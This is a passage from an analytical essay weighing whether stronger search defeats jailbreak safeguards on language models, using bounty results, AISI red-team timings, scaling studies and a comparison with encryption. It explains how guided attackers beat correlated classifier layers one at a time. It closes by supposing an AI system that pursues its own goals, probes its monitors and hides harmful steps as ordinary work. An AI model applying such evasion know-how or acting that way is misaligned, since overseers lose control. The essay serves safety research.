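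Willison (2024) quotes a similar warning from Nicholas Carlini, who has spent years breaking defences. Researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years on how to stop small changes to a picture from fooling an image classifier, and by Carlini's account made very limited progress. He told people working on language models that they had a harder problem and perhaps less time.

Javier Rando's view is closest to the weak-attacker reading. In *Do not write jailbreak papers* (ICLR Blogposts), he grants that systems are getting more robust in practice, but attributes most of this to closed systems with many components that attackers can't inspect. He adds that worst-case robustness remains unsolved. Davies, who measured much of the progress, also thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

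Among named experts, Gleave comes closest to arguing that rising cost counts against the claim, having changed his mind about whether defenders can win. But he limits this view to detailed, extended help from closed models with several monitors, and does not apply it to constraining a powerful AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined AI systems that nobody can jailbreak in a 2025 forecast, but Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that the forecast gave no empirical evidence for this.

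### The symmetry of evidence

Suppose that someone gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. They think easy jailbreaks are 90% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. When easy jailbreaks appear, their belief should rise to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=60\%.$$

By the same figures, hard jailbreaks are 10% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if it is false. If hard ones appear instead, belief should fall to

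$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.4}=20\%.$$

Confidence falls more after hard jailbreaks than it rises after easy ones because this person thought hard ones were less likely. They expected easy jailbreaks with 75% probability, which would raise their confidence to 60%, and hard ones with 25% probability, which would lower it to 20%. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the 50% they started with. Someone who would become more confident after one result and no less confident after the other already has a reason to be more confident before seeing either.

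Anyone who dismisses hard jailbreaks as evidence against the claim because people are weak optimizers can't cite the easy jailbreaks on ChatGPT's first day as evidence for it. If people would have struggled either way, hard jailbreaks are equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Easy jailbreaks must then be equally likely too, since the probabilities of hard and easy jailbreaks add up to 100% in each case.

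There is a good reply to this. If a weak search beats a safeguard, a strong search would certainly beat it, while a weak search that fails leaves open what a strong one would do. Success and failure therefore do not carry equal weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a strong search would beat some particular safeguard, and that people find a jailbreak half the time when a strong search could and never otherwise. If people succeed, the 90% becomes 100%. If they fail, it becomes

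$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1}\approx82\%.$$

Suppose we are 90% confident that a strong search could beat a particular safeguard. If people would beat such a safeguard only 5% of the time, their failure lowers that confidence only to about 89.5%.

The weak-attacker reading is right that a weak search's failure to break a safeguard is only slight evidence against the claim, but it is wrong if it treats that failure as no evidence at all. The reply also works for only one safeguard at a time. The jailbreaks on ChatGPT's first day proved that a strong search would have beaten its original safeguards, but the dispute is over whether much better safeguards would fall too. Generalizing from the safeguards that failed in 2022 to later systems assumes that safeguards fail in similar ways, and the later systems' resistance is evidence against that assumption.

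The two kinds of result came from different tests, which is a better reason to treat them differently. Andreoletti's claim concerns what a model learns from its training. Comparable evidence against it would be a model that refused reliably by itself, without years of patching. A model behind a classifier does not provide that evidence, because the classifier can block a harmful answer that the model would have given. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate with its external safeguards switched off, for example, is closer to the right test, although OpenAI had built the test prompts to defeat earlier models.

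The claim about optimization covers any imperfect safeguard, including a classifier, so the success of classifiers is relevant to it.

### Existence, effort and extrapolation

The rising effort needed to find a successful attack is almost no evidence about whether one exists. A universal jailbreak exists whether it takes ten minutes or 3,000 hours to find. The successful attacks on well-defended systems do show that those particular systems had vulnerabilities, regardless of how much effort the attacks took.

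Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved, within a simplified framework, that if a language model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and that the probability increases with the length of the prompt. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* thought this proof settled whether strong optimization defeats safeguards. The commenter first said that a long enough prompt could make the behaviour almost certain, but withdrew that after rereading Wolf's paper. The same commenter also suggested that the theorem might not cover a model with monitoring around it, and companies now sell systems of this kind. Even where the theorem applies, a working prompt would make no practical difference if it were too long for the model to read or for anyone to find.

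The evidence is stronger against the version about effort, in which competent attackers get through easily however many layers the designer adds. The added layers kept 183 people from winning the 2024 bounty, which was otherwise expected to be won quickly, so this version is false for attackers like them. A narrower version, limited to specialists such as AISI's, still stands because their published times fit Coral's figure of 24 hours.

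The time AISI took to find a universal jailbreak for biology rose from minutes to hours, although someone who had read only Coral's remarks about stacked defences would also have expected the layers to add very little.

The extrapolation version is hardest to test, because it concerns searchers much stronger than any that testers have used. Hard jailbreaks count against it a little, for the reason shown in the 82% calculation. They would count for more only alongside evidence about how the cost changes as the search gets stronger. If each tenfold improvement in search made jailbreaks ten times cheaper, a safeguard that now costs a person $100,000 to beat would cost only ten cents for a searcher a million times better.

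### Whether the weak-attacker reading can fail

In its loosest form, the weak-attacker reading is that some stronger search would have succeeded. This explains nothing, because it can be applied to any failed attack. The strongest possible search tries every input, so it finds a jailbreak whenever one exists. The loose form is therefore equivalent to the existence version, and no bounty can test it.

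The reading that people failed mainly because they search weakly adds something distinct only if it predicts how quickly cost falls. If it is right, the cost of a universal jailbreak should collapse when search gets cheaper or better guided. If the cost barely fell after a large improvement in search, weak search would not have been the main reason for the earlier failures.

The prediction has done well on price. At $20 an hour, the 3,700 hours behind the one universal jailbreak in the February challenge would be worth about $74,000. UK AISI's guided automated search succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330, roughly 1/220 as much, after months of development and on accounts that the company had agreed not to ban. Counting each chat as one try, the program needed about twice as many tries as the participants had made, so the saving came from a much lower cost per try. *The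 Attacker Moves Second* gives reasons for caution about any such comparison. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average participant is a poor guide to a skilled one, and a program that makes far more attempts than a person may still be more efficient in time or in breaks found.

The evidence on whether expert guidance makes jailbreaks easier to find is mixed. In tests by Timm and colleagues, an expert's guidance helped greatly against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the resulting jailbreaks more often worked in three or more domains. The guided search found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also held. Guidance therefore did not make jailbreaks easy to find against these four models, though a supporter of the weak-attacker reading can fairly answer that 500 fixed combinations are still a weak search and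 that AISI's experts did break GPT-5.6 in hours.

In the most direct experiment on attacker strength, Panfilov and colleagues removed the safeguards from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 target models, in over 600 pairings. Each attacker imitated the methods of human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Success against a given target depended on the gap between the two models' scores, and dropped quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

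They converted each score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and defined the gap $\delta$ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their median curve for the chance that an attack succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}.$$

They assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. By this curve, that person would succeed about 73% of the time against a target scoring 76%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 7% against one scoring 96%.

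This provides an independent reason to expect jailbreaks to get harder for people, which the weak-attacker reading otherwise lacks. If models keep improving and people do not, human attackers will fail more often, even if an AI attacker as capable as the target would do as well as before. Jailbreaks could then keep getting harder for people for years without safeguards becoming any safer against strong searchers.

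But this can't be the main explanation of the rise so far, because it doesn't account for the gap between biology and other subjects within a single model. Capability also mattered much less in AISI's competition data than in Panfilov and colleagues' results. Their targets ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and capability may matter more across such a wide range than among leading models.

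Some of Panfilov and colleagues' own results also go against the prediction of a collapse. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attackers much more capable than the trend would suggest they could. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training and conclude that well-guarded models can resist far stronger attackers. But some of these models resisted attacks partly by refusing harmless requests as well, and the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%, which is weak by current standards. The study also measured success on single requests and did not test separate classifiers.

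The weak-attacker reading has so far passed more tests than it has failed. The tests have not shown that cost keeps falling as search improves, and whether it does depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

### A race between layers and tries

The simplest model of the contest assumes that the layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth, gives the rule. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, the attack gets past all of them with probability

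$$\prod_i m_i.$$

If each layer lets through a quarter of attacks, then $n$ layers let through one in $4^n$, and an attacker guessing blindly needs $4^n$ tries on average. Suppose that tries become $K$ times cheaper. To restore the old cost, the defender has to add

$$\log_4 K$$

layers. A thousandfold fall in the price of a try cancels about five layers, since $4^5$ is 1,024. A millionfold fall cancels about ten.

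In this model the defender is in a decent position, because each new layer multiplies the attacker's difficulty but only adds to the share of harmless requests refused. Five more layers that each refused one harmless request in 2,000 would together refuse about one in 400, which a company might accept. But it is hard to find five more layers whose failures are unrelated to those of the existing layers.

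Real layers do not fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier measurement of seven defences around one open-weight model, which an adaptive attacker tried to beat with single messages. In all 15 pairs of layers that the researchers could measure, an attack that beat one layer was more likely to beat the other. The correlations ran from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no connection, and attacks got past several layers together more often than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. When the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, nearly all the correlations disappeared. The layers seem to have failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for every layer to catch.

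An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose that 30% of attacks are hard to catch and get past any one layer 80% of the time, while the other 70% never get past anything. Each layer then lets through 24% of attacks, about a quarter, as before. The correlation between two layers is about 0.74, near the top of the measured range. Five independent layers that each passed a quarter would let through about 0.1% of attacks. These five let through

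$$0.3\times0.8^5\approx10\%,$$

a hundred times as many.

Guided search makes the defender's position worse. In this example, a blind attacker needs about ten tries, while one who has learned to recognize the hard attacks and sends only those needs about three. Each new layer removes only a fifth of that attacker's attacks, so a thousandfold fall in the price of a try cancels the effect of about 31 layers instead of five.

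Guidance helps even more if the attacker can beat the layers one at a time, as UK AISI did. If each try has a one-in-four chance of beating a given layer, beating five layers separately takes about 20 tries, compared with 1,024 for beating all five at once. The blind model also leaves out the advantage of starting from a blocked attempt that nearly worked instead of a random one.

Coral made a similar point about hiding keys in seven places, but her conclusion that a designer should rely on one defence that is supposed to hold does not follow so easily. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because each depends on things that can fail, such as the people who write the code and the machines that run it. Very high safety therefore usually requires several protections. Both arguments can be right, in which case designers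 should judge a new layer by the attacks it stops that the others miss, and a seventh layer that fails on the same attacks as the first six adds very little protection.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured a race of this kind in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly used classifiers, trained for tasks such as recognizing spam, with 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters. In each round of defence, they attacked the classifier and then trained it on those attacks. Five rounds cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. They then calculated how much computing an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender used more for training.

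For every model size, the attacker's bill grew more slowly than the defender's. If the attacker needs computing $A$ when the defender has spent $D$ on training, their results follow roughly

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, an invented value, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make attacks only ten times as expensive. When both sides doubled their spending, the attacks succeeded more often.

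This supports the extrapolation version of the claim, but another of their results counts against it. Larger models started from a better position, and the whole curve moved in the defender's favour as size increased. Howe and colleagues say that if this continued, attack would eventually cost more than defence. Larger classifiers were also more robust to a slightly changed version of the attack they had trained on, although none was reliably robust to a more thoroughly changed one.

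The comparison puts defenders at a greater disadvantage than it may seem, because Howe and colleagues gave their strongest attacker access to the classifier's internal workings, which outsiders attacking a company's system don't have. The defender also trains only once, while the attacker in this study had to spend compute again on every example. Gleave, one of the researchers, was later optimistic about defences that use several monitors, which the study did not test.

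A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before they replied. In many cases, though with important exceptions, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the reasoning got longer, without any training against those attacks. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while attackers could not see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it made the models less robust. They add that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract it or reach it through the tools a model uses.

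### The contrast with encryption

Encryption shows that a safeguard can be breakable in principle and still withstand enormous searches. One commenter on *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* made this point against the idea that the existence of jailbreaks proves defence to be hopeless. Every encrypted message can be unlocked with the correct key, but the message is safe because finding that key takes too much computation.

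A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. If each try comes to take an attacker a thousandth of the work, the defender can restore the original difficulty by adding ten bits. The longer key adds almost no work for the defender and does not lock out any honest user.

Adding another classifier layer takes far more resources than ten bits. A company has to design the layer, train it, run it on traffic and accept any refusals of harmless requests. In the example above, the layer multiplies a blind attacker's work by four but a guided attacker's by only 1.25.

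The deeper difference is how much a failed attempt reveals. In a good cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces text as meaningless as a random key does, so an attacker can't tell how close the guess was. If wrong keys gave hints, the search would be easy. Someone who can ask questions that each rule out half the remaining options finds one option in a million with 20 questions, while trying them one by one takes about 500,000 attempts on average. Jailbreaking lies somewhere between these cases, and the results of guided searches suggest that failed attempts reveal enough to be a concern.

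Encryption also has an exact definition of success. A message either decrypts or it doesn't, so the designer never has to decide whether an almost correct key should count. No such definition separates advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Arbital's condition about exact definitions applies here too, and it explains why a defender can't strengthen a safeguard the way a designer strengthens encryption by lengthening the key.

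The comparison does count against the effort version in one respect, because nothing in the idea of optimization rules out attack taking far more effort than defence. Coral's own examples of failure are home-made codes rather than good ones. Whether classifiers can achieve such a large gap depends on the classifiers themselves, and the measurements so far suggest a much smaller one.

### Outpricing realistic attackers

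Defenders may need far less security than a cipher provides. Engineers have long rated locks and codes by their work factor, the effort it takes to break them, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose the attack that pays best. In their view, a defender should aim at "raising the adversarial cost floor high enough to deter realistic threat actors" instead of perfect robustness.

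The floor is the amount of computing needed for the least demanding attack that works, and raising it is harder than raising the average. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computing three kinds of attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. In the Qwen2.5 family, moving from the smallest model to one 14 times as large multiplied the computing needed by 20 for the most demanding attack but by only 2.8 for the least demanding. Some of that 2.8-fold increase came from the larger model using more computing for each answer. Special safety training for another model, Qwen3-4B, raised the computing needed for its least demanding attack by about 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The same training made the most demanding attack easier, since that attack succeeded on half of the requests only after the training.

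These were small open models without classifiers, and the attackers had at most ten tries per request. The lesson about the cheapest attack still applies to large systems, where a company achieves little by doubling the cost of the attacks it knows about if a cheaper one remains.

For misuse, the argument from rising cost is strong. Someone who wants help with a weapon has limited money and skill, may have other ways to get the information, and risks exposure with every blocked attempt. A safeguard works against such a person if breaking it takes more money, effort and risk than the help is worth, even if someone else could break it. The commenter who discussed cryptography made the same point in reply to *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, saying that the issue is always whether defenders can make discovery expensive enough, and that they often can.

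But the cost of finding a jailbreak depends on how good the search methods are. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $1 million to find and the richest realistic attacker would pay $100,000. If better tools made searching ten times cheaper each year, that attacker could afford the search after one year, unless the company had improved the safeguard in the meantime. AISI accepts this in its idea of an adaptation buffer, which treats the safeguard as a way to gain time.

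The reply is much weaker against the extrapolation version. It relies on realistic attackers having known weaknesses, and the extrapolation version is about a searcher without them. Such a searcher does not need a bigger budget, because it can find the same jailbreak with less effort. A company can study criminals to show that a safeguard is too expensive for any criminal now alive to break. But to show that the safeguard would hold against something that searches a million times better, the company would have to know how the effort required falls over that whole range, and existing tests cover only a small part of it.

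An outsider attempting a jailbreak also differs from an AI system whose own goals favour getting round its constraints. The outsider has to find prompts that elicit help the company forbids, and the company can watch the account, block the text and train on the failed attempts. The AI system would search for a way round by itself, without depending on a person to start each attempt, and it might have information about how its monitors work. Its harmful steps might also look like ordinary work, which a classifier for chemical weapons content is not trained to detect. In one respect the outsider is the harder opponent, because people with hostile aims certainly exist, whereas developers have some influence over whether an AI system has such goals at all. That was Christiano's answer to Arbital. The bounties did not test it, because the hostile goals in all of them belonged to the people writing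 the prompts.
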